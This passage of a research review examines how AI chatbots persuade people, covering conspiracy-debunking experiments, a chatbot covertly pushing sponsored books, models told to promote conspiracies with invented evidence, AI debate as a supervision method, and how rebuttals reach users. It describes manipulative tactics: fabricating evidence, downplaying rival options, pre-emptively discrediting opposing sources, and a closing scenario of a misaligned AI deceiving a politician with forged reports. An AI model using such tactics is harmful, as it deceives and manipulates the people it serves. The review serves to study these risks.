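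The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. Each group received a version of the conversation with one feature changed. The second had 903 participants, used GPT-5.2, and compared the standard conversation to a single message and to a chat about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

| Version | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
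| Standard conversation, with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One message written for the participant, no conversation | 11.8 |
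| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

The researchers measured belief differently in two further versions, and the results stayed much the same. In the second experiment, 23 per cent of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5 per cent after the unrelated chat.

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the conversation's effect. After adjusting for initial beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimate that it reduced the effect by 7.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4), or about two thirds. Without evidence, the chatbot still told participants that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of conversations, its first message asked them to think of the people caught up in the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. On average,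 it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

Lin and colleagues found the same in two of the elections they studied. When they told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the rival groups fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

In all these experiments, neither version of the chatbot faced an opponent, yet the version without evidence lost most of its effect. Even with nobody to contradict it, a chatbot evidently needs facts or arguments to persuade. But the instructions ruled out reasoning as well as facts, and a referee of the election study called similar wording "extremely lobotomizing". Some of the loss may therefore come from leaving the model with hardly any way to make a case. Costello and colleagues accept that they removed several features at once, including sources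 and precise claims.

The single message had an estimated 79 per cent of the standard conversation's effect (95% interval 58 to 101 per cent). That is somewhat more than the two thirds in the British study, perhaps because the model wrote each message in response to the participant's own reasons, whereas the British participants read a text of only 200 words. The interval is wide, so the conversation may have added a good deal or nothing. Either way, most of the effect did not depend on the chatbot rebutting objections one by one.

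The version with shorter replies casts doubt on explaining persuasion by the number of claims. It averaged 17.7 claims per conversation, compared with 26.2 in the standard version. At the British rate of 0.3 points per claim, that difference should have lowered the estimate by about 2.6 points. Instead, the estimate was 2.7 points higher, and its interval (1.5 lower to 6.9 higher) excludes a drop of that size. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted claims differently and studied different subjects, but it suggests that an argument with the right evidence does not need every extra claim the model could add. Quattrociocchi's reading of the British study, that quantity persuades people and quality does not, therefore looks too strong.

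Costello and colleagues found no detectable difference when they told participants about the AI's aim, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr roughly halved their chatbot's effect by showing people its instructions. Those instructions included an order to hide its purpose, which may have put people on guard more than a plain announcement would. The two results may also be closer than they seem, because Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points between versions in their first experiment. Their interval is compatible with a reduction of up to 6.1 points in the AI's effect.

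Other parts of the study bear more directly on opposing voices. Before the conversation, participants in the second experiment said whether people close to them had ever agreed with the conspiracy theory, and how often they had heard arguments against it or discussed it with people who disagreed. Because the chatbot argued against the theory, the counter-message came from friends who believed in it, while people who had argued against it were on the chatbot's side.

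Neither friends' agreement nor earlier arguments against the theory detectably changed the effect. The effect was an estimated 1.8 points smaller for each standard deviation of extra agreement among friends, with an interval from 4.8 points smaller to 1.2 points larger. For earlier arguments against the theory, the estimate was 0.7 points smaller, with an interval from 3.5 points smaller to 2.1 points larger.

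The result for friends is the study's closest test of opposition, and it is weak evidence against the idea that chatbots succeed only where nobody has argued the other side. Among the quarter of participants whose friends agreed most, the conversation reduced belief by 7.3 points relative to the unrelated chat, compared with about 13 for participants as a whole. The data are noisy enough that they could easily obscure a real difference. The researchers also did not assign people their friends, and the friends were not present to answer the chatbot's evidence.

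The result for earlier counterarguments raises a problem for the familiarity explanation of the small American election effect. If facts persuade less once people have heard them, participants who had heard more arguments against their theory should have moved less. But those participants may not have heard these particular arguments, and Costello and colleagues suggest that the right evidence may matter more than the amount. Participants did move less the weaker they thought the earlier arguments had been, by 3.5 points per standard deviation.

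Across this study and two earlier experiments combined, the effect also grew with trust in AI, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale. People with fairly low trust still lost 10.7 points of belief. When asked why their belief had fallen, participants mostly mentioned the chatbot's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise.

All this applies to a chatbot with plenty of good evidence on its side. A chatbot defending a falsehood has to argue without such evidence or invent it, so an informed opponent could weaken its case more.

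### A chatbot that sells books

Shopping is simpler to study because researchers can observe a choice instead of a rating. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one from a catalogue of about 5,500. They secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

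When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4 per cent of participants chose one. The share was 26.8 per cent with a chatbot that also showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally, a difference that could easily be chance. It rose to 61.2 per cent when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take the sponsored books. Results did not clearly differ between the five language models they tested.

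Moving the choice into a private chat therefore had little effect by itself, which is evidence against the idea that a chatbot's influence comes from the channel. It is weaker evidence about whether the missing opponent matters, because the neutral chatbot made no argument for an opponent to answer.

The results for the persuasive chatbot are more informative because of how it treated the unsponsored books. It attached warnings and reservations to them 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored books. It was also much more likely to describe unsponsored books briefly and flatly. These two habits predicted whether people chose a sponsored book better than any of the ways the chatbot praised sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues did not assign the habits at random, so they cannot be sure that the habits caused the choices.

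Still, the pattern shows how the lack of an opponent could matter. Participants learned about the rival books mainly from a chatbot whose job was to sell them something else. On an ordinary shopping site, each book has its publisher's blurb and readers' reviews, and a shopper can look elsewhere. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to search the web, so the 61.2 per cent figure might have been lower if participants had been free to look for the other side.

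Telling people about the sponsorship did not clearly reduce how often they chose sponsored books. Among participants who were warned beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books, 55.5 per cent still chose one. When the chatbot had to hide its intentions, it toned down its sales pitch and the share fell to 40.7 per cent, but participants also found it harder to tell which books it was promoting.

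The stakes were low, as more than 60 per cent of participants in every group took a dollar when offered it in place of the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot. Someone choosing a pension or a medical treatment would have more reason to seek a second opinion.

### An experiment with a live opponent

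The experiments in this section varied the chatbot's evidence, its instructions, the length of its replies and how researchers introduced it. None varied whether an opponent answered the chatbot, so they cannot show how much an opponent's answer would matter.

The debunking study can't show how much a live opponent would have weakened its effects, because no participant met one. The standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points, and the one without evidence reduced it by 3.8. An opponent might have halved those reductions, to about 5.5 and 1.9 points, or made no difference, and the study's results fit either possibility. So even if evidence is essential to the effect, the missing opponent can still account for much of the effect's size.

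A direct test would randomly assign people to have the same conversation with or without a live opponent. Participants might discuss a proposed tax with a chatbot that argues for it. One group would talk only to the chatbot. In another, a second adviser would immediately reply to each of the chatbot's messages with the best case against it, in the same window. Experiments that compare one adviser with two opposed advisers come close to this design.

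An opponent makes the conversation longer and divides the user's attention, so the test should include a third group with a neutral companion who adds the same amount of background information. A control group would talk about something else. Two more groups would read a message supporting the tax, one with a written rebuttal and one without, to find out whether opposition weakens a conversation more than it weakens a written message.

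Here is one set of invented results, on a scale where 100 means full support for the tax:

| Group | Average support afterwards |
|---|---|
| Unrelated conversation | 50 |
| Persuasive chatbot alone | 59 |
| Persuasive chatbot and neutral companion | 58 |
| Persuasive chatbot and opponent | 53 |
| Written message alone | 56 |
| Written message and written reply | 50 |

The chatbot alone moves people 9 points. Adding an opponent reduces this by 6 points, but adding a neutral companion who doesn't argue reduces it by 1, so opposition itself accounts for 5. On these numbers, more than half of the chatbot's effect depends on the absence of an opponent. But the written message also loses 6 points when someone replies to it, so the conversation stays 3 points ahead with or without an opponent. The missing opponent would then explain much of the effect's size, but not why a chatbot persuades better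 than a written message. The lack of an opponent would be a particular advantage of chatbots if the conversation lost 6 points and the message lost only 2.

The researchers would have to decide whether the chatbot can see what its opponent writes. If it can, it will change its argument, and the two conversations will differ in more than the opponent's presence. Hiding the opponent's messages from the chatbot makes for a cleaner comparison, but a real debater would respond to them. The researchers could add a group in which the chatbot can see the messages and respond.

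They would also have to choose how strong the opponent should be. Chong and Druckman found that a strong frame generally beats a weak one, so a weak opponent would make opposition look useless. The same language model, instructed to argue the other side, would be a good match for the chatbot. A human volunteer would be closer to everyday life but could answer only a fraction of the chatbot's claims.

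Running the test on both famous and obscure issues would show whether the missing opponent matters most where users know least.

Such an experiment would be feasible. With about 350 people in each group they compared, Costello and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of 4.6 points. Detecting a difference half that size takes about four times as many people, or about 1,400 per group. An experiment with six groups would need about 8,400 participants, roughly a ninth of the number in the British study.

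## What a rebuttal does when it comes after the conversation

An opponent who is absent from a conversation with a chatbot can still reply to it later. If the reply reverses the change in the user's belief, the private setting only delayed the opposing argument, but if the user keeps the new belief, the chatbot gained an advantage from speaking first and without opposition.

### Misleading people and then correcting them

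Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots deliberately mislead people and then corrected the misinformation. Across four experiments, 3,996 US adults each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated the theory's truth between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. They then randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false.

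The models had permission to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The fourth used models that were then among the most advanced.

| Experiment and model | Change in belief when the model promoted the theory, in points | Change when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
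| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models could lie, they promoted theories about as well as they debunked them, although debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour.

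The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of the conversations where it was instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. The GPT-5 that Jones and colleagues tested had never abandoned a false answer, so newer models are not necessarily more obedient. Obedience probably depends more on what a developer trains a model to refuse than on how new the model is.

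Everyone a model had tried to convince of a theory then received a two-step correction. First they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. Then they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the first model's instructions, and was told to rebut each false claim. They rated the theory a third time immediately afterwards.

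The correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving participants 5.8 and 3.2 points below where they had started. One person began 49 per cent sure that the government was spreading "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. Their certainty rose to 99 per cent after the first chatbot made its case and fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

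Corrections reversed the effect again in the fourth experiment, even though they came from GPT-4o and the first conversations were with more advanced models. People who had talked to a debunking chatbot also had a corrective conversation, and the debunking effect remained, so a second conversation doesn't simply move people back towards their original opinion.

These results show that a belief formed in an unanswered conversation can be corrected within minutes. They are weaker evidence about ordinary rebuttals. The correcting chatbot could address the first one's exact claims, while opponents of a private chatbot have to guess what it said. The correction reached every participant while the claims were still fresh in their minds. Before the correction, participants were also told that the AI had probably misled them, a warning that viewers of a television debate about a tax don't get.

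Costello and colleagues did not vary these features, so we don't know how much each contributed. The announcement alone might have had a large effect, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure of their chatbot's instructions had one without rebutting any claims.

Other research gives mixed evidence on whether the form of a correction matters. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments, one in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and one after the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to a chatbot reduced people's new conspiracy beliefs compared with reading a fact sheet or chatting about something else. Many everyday rebuttals are more like the fact sheet. But in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), an experiment with 102 participants, belief in a chatbot's error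 fell by about the same amount whether the chatbot itself, an expert or a web page corrected it. With about 34 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

### Why ending below the starting point is not enough

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the misleading conversation, and participants did end up believing the conspiracy theory less than they had before the conversation. But this doesn't show that the conversation's effect was gone. That effect is the difference between people who had the conversation and people who did not, and a good argument against the theory would lower belief in the second group too.

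No group in these experiments received the correction after a neutral conversation or no conversation. The closest substitute in the first two experiments is the group that talked only to a debunking chatbot. In the first experiment, that group's belief in their theories ended 12.1 points below where it started. Among people who had first heard the case for the theory, belief ended only 5.8 points below, which left it about 6 points higher than in the debunking-only group. In the second experiment, the difference was almost 10 points.

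By that comparison, nearly half of the original 13.6-point gain remained after the correction in the first experiment, and most of the gain remained in the second. The comparison is rough, because the debunking chatbot could choose its best arguments and even invent evidence, while the correcting chatbot had to address particular false claims. If the correction would have lowered belief by only 6 points in someone whom no chatbot had misled, then almost none of the gain from the misleading conversation remained in the first experiment.

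The results are therefore consistent with the rebuttal removing all of the chatbot's effect or leaving a substantial part of it. In the formula for the average shift, c is the amount by which a rebuttal narrows the gap. If the correction would also have moved people the chatbot had not tried to persuade, c is smaller than 19.2 points. Giving the correction to a group that had only chatted about cats and dogs would show how much smaller.

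A correction aimed at false claims also has less to correct when most of the claims are true. In the third experiment, instructing the model to use only accurate information cut the share of false claims in the case for the theory from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. The persuasive effect fell by about two thirds, partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of conversations. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of the standard model's. It picked out suggestive facts and left out the context that made them harmless.

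Costello and colleagues point out that fact-checkers cannot flag an accurate statement. Someone rebutting it has to supply the missing context, which takes longer and requires knowing what the chatbot left out. This problem is likely to be common in politics, since someone can make a one-sided case for a tax without any false claims.

The fourth experiment suggests another obstacle to later rebuttal. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people willing to post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that share by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but all three increases could be due to chance. People had moved towards the theory without becoming much more willing to say so publicly. This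 limits how far the belief spreads, but friends who would have contradicted it may never hear about it.

### When the reply comes days or weeks later

Chong and Druckman's 2007 experiments presented both sides in one sitting. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), they separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the later message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

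Zaller's model explains why. In the tax example, the opponents' two reasons brought the voter back from 60 to 50. But if the voter has forgotten one of the supporters' reasons by the time the reply comes, only five of the eleven remaining reasons favour the tax. The opinion then drops to about 45, and the opponents win because they spoke last, even though their case was no stronger.

The earlier message kept its effect on people who evaluated information as it arrived. They formed an opinion immediately, kept it even after the reasons for it had faded from memory, and used it to judge later messages. In an experiment on the Patriot Act, a US anti-terrorism law, Chong and Druckman encouraged some participants to do this by asking them to rate how each statement affected their support for the law.

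A conversation may have a similar effect, because users have to respond to the chatbot's arguments as they read them. If so, a chatbot that speaks first could keep more of its advantage over a later rebuttal than a leaflet could. Nobody has shown this directly, and users who write little themselves may behave more like leaflet readers.

The correction of conspiracy beliefs came too soon after the conversation to show how well a delayed rebuttal would work. The first chatbot's arguments were still fresh, which should have made the belief harder to change, but participants could also match each rebuttal to a claim they had just read. Weeks later, they might remember the conclusion but not the claims, and a point-by-point rebuttal would then achieve less.

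Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested a private conversation against a later counter-message. In Miami, 56 canvassers went door to door, and 501 voters came to the door. The conversations lasted about ten minutes. The canvassers talked with some voters about transgender people and a new local law protecting them from discrimination. They asked these voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider how that experience was similar to the lives of transgender people. They talked with the other voters about recycling.

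Six weeks later, the researchers asked both groups about the law, showed them one of three hostile advertisements from campaigns elsewhere, and immediately asked again. They repeated the question three months after the conversation. Voters answered on a scale from −3 to +3, and the last column converts the gap between the groups to a 100-point scale.

| Time of measurement | Gap in support for the law | Equivalent on a 100-point scale |
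|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, before the advertisement | 0.36 | 6.0 |
| Six weeks, just after the advertisement | 0.40 | 6.7 |
| Three months | 0.30 | 5.0 |

The advertisement lowered support in both groups and did not change the gap between them. By three months, support had recovered in both groups, but the voters who had discussed transgender people were still more supportive. Because both groups saw the advertisement, this experiment could measure the gap that the conspiracy experiments could not.

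The evidence of an effect on support for the law is not strong, however. The gaps after the advertisement and at three months were statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction, and both would narrowly have missed the usual two-sided standard. Surveys at three days and three weeks had found no gap. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many voters in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition from the six-week survey onwards, a plan they recorded before running that survey. The evidence is stronger for their broader measure of acceptance of transgender people, which showed a clear difference in all four surveys.

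The two rebuttals also had different targets. The correcting chatbot disputed the claims that had changed people's minds, while the advertisement attacked the law with stereotypes about transgender people and could not dispute a voter's own memory of an unfair judgement. Opponents of a private chatbot will usually be in the advertiser's position, because they don't know what it said. They may lower support for the chatbot's side among everybody and still leave its users more supportive than other people.

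### Preparing the listener for the rebuttal

The Miami canvassers had shown voters a video with arguments from both sides, so the later advertisement may not have been entirely new to them. Some exposure to the other side can strengthen an opinion, an effect that the psychologist William McGuire compared to vaccination in the 1960s and called inoculation. The persuader warns people that someone will attack their view, presents a weak form of the attack, and refutes it or helps them refute it. When the real attack comes, they expect it and have an answer ready.

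A chatbot arguing for a tax could do this in its last few messages. It might say that business groups will soon claim the tax destroys jobs, present the least convincing version of that claim, and explain what is wrong with it. A user who later hears a careful economist make the point on the news may mistake it for the weak version the chatbot already rebutted.

Private conversation suits this technique. Someone writing a leaflet has to guess which objections readers will hear, whereas a chatbot can ask what the user has already heard and which sources the user trusts, then attack those sources in advance. A chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory might predict that officials will deny everything, so that their denial looks like confirmation. Opponents cannot see the conversation, so they do not know that the user has already heard a distorted reply to their best argument.

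In the formula, inoculation would reduce c, the effect of a rebuttal on those who meet one. It could also reduce k, the share who meet one, if users stop listening to sources the chatbot has discredited. The technique carries some risk for the persuader, because it introduces objections the user might never have come across. If the real argument is much better than the chatbot's version, the user may start to doubt the chatbot as well.

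Costello and colleagues did not compare a chatbot that inoculated its users against later correction with one that did not. Their correction might have achieved less with inoculated users, although telling people that the AI had misled them would probably have weakened the inoculation too.

### One adviser compared with two

With two AI advisers, a person can hear the rebuttal before their belief has settled. In AI debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. Researchers study this setup because they hope it will help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct about half the time.

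*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used questions about texts that the advisers could read and the judges could not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific and technological developments that few people know much about.

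All the judges in the table are people. The figures show how often they gave the right answer at the end.

| Study | Advisers | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 48.8% | 57.6% |

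Adding an opposing adviser made judges more accurate in four of the five comparisons. The exception used AI advisers from 2023, which were poor at defending wrong answers, so a lone adviser did less harm. This suggests that an opposing adviser becomes more valuable as AI advisers get better at persuading.

The two groups in Carro and colleagues' experiment started at different levels. Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3 per cent, while those with one adviser slipped from 51.3 per cent, though that decline could be due to chance. The presence of an opponent was also not the only difference, because the first group read finished debates while the second could question its adviser.

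AI models acting as judges did not consistently benefit from having two opposed advisers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues' results show the effect of an opponent most clearly. When a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer, 51 per cent of judges who had started with the right one abandoned it. When a second adviser defended the right answer, between 12 and 20 per cent abandoned it, depending on how confident they had been.

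The opponent also made correct advice less persuasive, though the effect on false advice was larger. A lone adviser who was right persuaded 75 per cent of the judges who had started out wrong. When a second adviser defended the wrong answer, between 33 and 62 per cent of them switched to the right one.

A lone adviser is a problem mainly when it is wrong. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges ended up right about 84 per cent of the time after hearing one correct adviser, and 37 per cent after one incorrect adviser. After debates, they were right 70 per cent of the time. On these numbers, people would do better with a single adviser than with a debate if the adviser were right more than about 70 per cent of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likewise limits the advantage of debate to experiments in which the lone adviser has to defend the wrong answer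 half the time.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how political attitudes would change. Whether a tax is fair has no agreed answer, so researchers cannot score judges on it. An opponent helps on factual questions because one side has the facts in its favour and can expose the other's mistakes. When both sides have a reasonable case, an opponent may leave people closer to where they began. The judges in these experiments were also trying to find the right answer, whereas voters may be defending a party or an interest.

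Accuracy can also stay about the same while many people change their minds. With a single adviser, Rahman and colleagues' judges changed more than a third of their judgements, but the changes towards and away from the truth nearly cancelled out, so accuracy only fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. For attitudes, the number of changes is more useful than accuracy. Sceptical judges changed their answer in 35 per cent of sessions with one adviser and 28 per cent with two, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges with mainstream views changed theirs in 38 per cent of sessions with one adviser and 24 per cent with two. If political opinions behaved in the same way, a live opponent would prevent some of the changes but far from all of them.

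Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions, but used a language model as the judge. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage because nobody could answer its final argument. If people respond the same way, a rebuttal after a private conversation would benefit from coming last, provided that it reaches the user.

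## What else users hear once the conversation is over

In the rebuttal experiments, researchers made sure that participants received the reply. Ordinary users hear the other side only if they come across it through the news, a search, a friend, a campaign or another chatbot. In the formula for the average shift, k is the share of users who later meet a rebuttal in one of these ways. Nobody seems to have measured k directly, but surveys show where people get their information and how often they check what a chatbot tells them.

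Other information can also weaken a chatbot's effect without rebutting what it said. In the tax example, the chatbot's two reasons leave one voter at 60 per cent (six favourable reasons out of ten), while a similar voter who never had the conversation stays at 50 per cent (four out of eight). Over the next month both follow the news, and each accepts ten more reasons for the tax and ten against. The first voter then has 16 favourable reasons out of 30, or 53 per cent, and the second has 14 out of 28, or 50 per cent. The gap shrinks from ten points to about three. In Zaller's model, then, the chatbot's effect depends on how much users hear about the subject as well as whether they hear a reply.

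### News and search

Very few people get their news only from chatbots. The Reuters Institute, a research centre for journalism, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its *Digital News Report*, according to the University of Oxford. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of them used social media and video networks for news, 52 per cent used television and 51 per cent used news organisations' own sites and apps. The *Digital News Report*'s chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), reports that 10 per cent used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent called AI their main source.

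The use of chatbots for news has grown mostly outside the UK and the US, where Press Gazette (2026) notes that it is not rising. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 American adults in August 2025. Its summary, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, reports that 9 per cent got news from chatbots often or sometimes and 75 per cent never did. Another Pew poll, described in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, asked where Americans look first when news breaks. A preferred news organisation came top with 36 per cent, ahead of search engines (28 per cent), social media (19 per cent), family and friends (5 per cent) and chatbots (1 per cent).

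These surveys suggest that most users have plenty of other sources, but they covered news, and someone who never reads news through a chatbot may still ask one about a tax or a vaccine. The Reuters Institute found that 18 per cent of the most intensive news consumers get news from chatbots, compared with 7 per cent of people who get news once a day. So the users most likely to get a chatbot's account of a political story are also likely to see other accounts.

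Users who see another account may not believe it. Among people who use chatbots, 44 per cent trust the news they get from them, while 37 per cent of all respondents trust most news most of the time. Some users probably trust chatbots more than newspapers, but these figures don't show that because they describe different groups.

Among people who use chatbots for news, 33 per cent ask them to judge how reliable a news source is. This use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free and readers have good reason to question an outlet's reliability. Asking a chatbot is sensible if it is impartial. But if it has been arguing for a tax and the user asks whether a newspaper that opposes the tax is trustworthy, the chatbot is assessing a source that disputes its own argument.

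Users can also open the sources a chatbot cites. Only 4 per cent of the Reuters Institute's respondents said they always or often do this, compared with 19 per cent for search engines and 17 per cent for social media, but most respondents don't use chatbots for news. Among those who do, the share is 42 per cent, according to the journalism network GIJN. Both figures are self-reported and may be too high, since people like to appear careful. Those who click through from a chatbot are more likely than search or social media users to say they want to verify the story or learn more about its source.

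Users who open a citation can discover that a chatbot misreported an article. Checking citations is much less useful against a one-sided selection, because the chatbot chose which articles to cite. For example, a chatbot arguing for a tax might accurately cite ten real articles, all written by supporters of the tax.

A fresh search is a better check, since the results don't come from the chatbot. But the user may still read a language model's answer, because search engines such as Google now place AI-written summaries among their results. Google restricts these summaries for breaking news but offers them for background questions, which a person checking an argument would probably ask.

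### What people choose to read

People who are free to look for opposing arguments may not want to. In most experiments on competing messages, researchers decide what participants read. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) gave participants an early frame about health care policy, let some of them choose what else to read, and followed all participants' opinions over time.

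Participants who chose their own information did not give the later message the extra weight that Chong and Druckman had found. They kept the opinion they had formed from the first frame and rejected later ones. The first frame's effect held up about as well as when the researchers repeated that frame several times.

In the tax example, the voter whom the chatbot moved to 60 might now prefer articles that support the tax. If this voter then accepts three more reasons for the tax and one against, nine of their 14 reasons favour it and their opinion rises to 64. The comparison voter, who reads more evenly and accepts two of each, stays at 50. The gap has grown from 10 points to 14, and the extra four points came from sources other than the chatbot.

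This finding is a serious problem for the idea that competition returns by itself once the chat is over, but it comes from a single policy issue and from written frames instead of conversations. People also can't choose everything they hear. They often come across news on social media while they are there for something else, according to the Reuters Institute.

### Friends, campaigns and a second chatbot

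Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, tested what happens when people talk to each other after reading a framed message. The messages presented campaign finance reform either as a question of free speech or as a way to limit special interests. Their effect persisted after conversations among people with a common perspective, but conversations that included conflicting perspectives eliminated it.

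A friend therefore acts as an opponent only if they see the matter differently. This puts private persuasion at a disadvantage that people who worry about it usually overlook. A television campaign can give a whole circle of friends the same frame, but a chatbot that persuades one member leaves the others with whatever mix of views they already had. If that person brings the subject up, the conversation may well resemble those in Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups.

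Other people can respond only if the user brings the subject up, and the people whom chatbots had moved towards conspiracy theories were not clearly more willing to post about them. People also tend to have friends who share their politics, so a user may hear no disagreement if the chatbot argued for a position popular in their circle. Friends' agreement made no detectable difference in the debunking experiments, but those friends had spoken before the chatbot did.

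Where campaigns exist, they are the most determined opponents. They pay to reach people who weren't looking for them, including people who would never click on the other side's article. But their messages reach both chatbot users and non-users, so they may leave most of the gap in place, as the Miami advertisement did. Nobody seems to have measured how many people who discuss an issue with a chatbot later receive a campaign's reply on it.

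A second chatbot could give a more precise answer, because the user can paste in the first one's argument and ask what is wrong with it. The Reuters Institute's chapter gives no figure for how many people consult more than one assistant. The practice might be worth encouraging because models behave differently. GPT-5.2, for example, mostly argued against the kind of conspiracy theories that Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted.

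The wording of the question matters, however. In the debate experiments, the second adviser protected people because researchers had assigned it to defend the other answer. A user who asks a second chatbot "Isn't it true that this tax would pay for itself?" hasn't asked it to argue the other side, and it may just agree. The second chatbot may also run on the same model as the first, even if the apps have different names.

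### Why an opponent may never turn up

People who want to counter what a chatbot has said have trouble doing so when only the user has seen the conversation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review, describes some reported cases in which patients tell their doctor that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. The doctor can then give general advice about chatbots but can't address the specific ideas that came out of the conversation.

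Outsiders who cannot see a private conversation can still question the same chatbot themselves. If a company has instructed it to favour a tax, journalists who ask about the tax will probably find the same slant and can publish the arguments it uses. They will not see how it adapted those arguments to one user's worries, and a company could in principle give the chatbot different instructions for different users.

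Many subjects also have no organised opposition. Suppose a voter knows one reason for a local planning rule and one against it. Two favourable reasons from a chatbot raise the voter's opinion from 50 to 75, because three of the four reasons now support the rule. On the tax, two reasons added only ten points. If the news never mentions the rule, no later reasons will dilute the chatbot's. Zaller's model therefore predicts that chatbots will have the largest and most lasting effects on obscure subjects, although voters may forget an argument sooner when nothing reminds them of it.

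Some of the least contested subjects are personal. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, and found that the distortions most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling. Claude might, for example, tell a user that someone in their life is a narcissist. The user won't find that claim disputed in the news. The person described could dispute it, but a user who already believes it may not want to ask them.

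A third obstacle is that apparently separate sources may depend on the same AI. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and each source is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Each independent report then doubles the odds that the claim is true, so six raise them to 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent. If all six sources repeat one AI's answer, they count as one source, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. A person who mistakes them for independent sources will be far too confident, and checking more such sources will make the overconfidence worse.

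The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* extends this into a warning about future systems. In its main example, a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, tries to convince a politician that a trusted adviser is disloyal. The AI makes the accusation itself. The politician also hears from a chief of staff who has noticed the adviser's absences, reads a critical think tank report that AI fabricated, and receives angry emails from constituents, some written by AI and the rest amplified by it. When the politician asks for evidence on the adviser's side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. The politician has then checked the claim in several places without hearing from an independent opponent.

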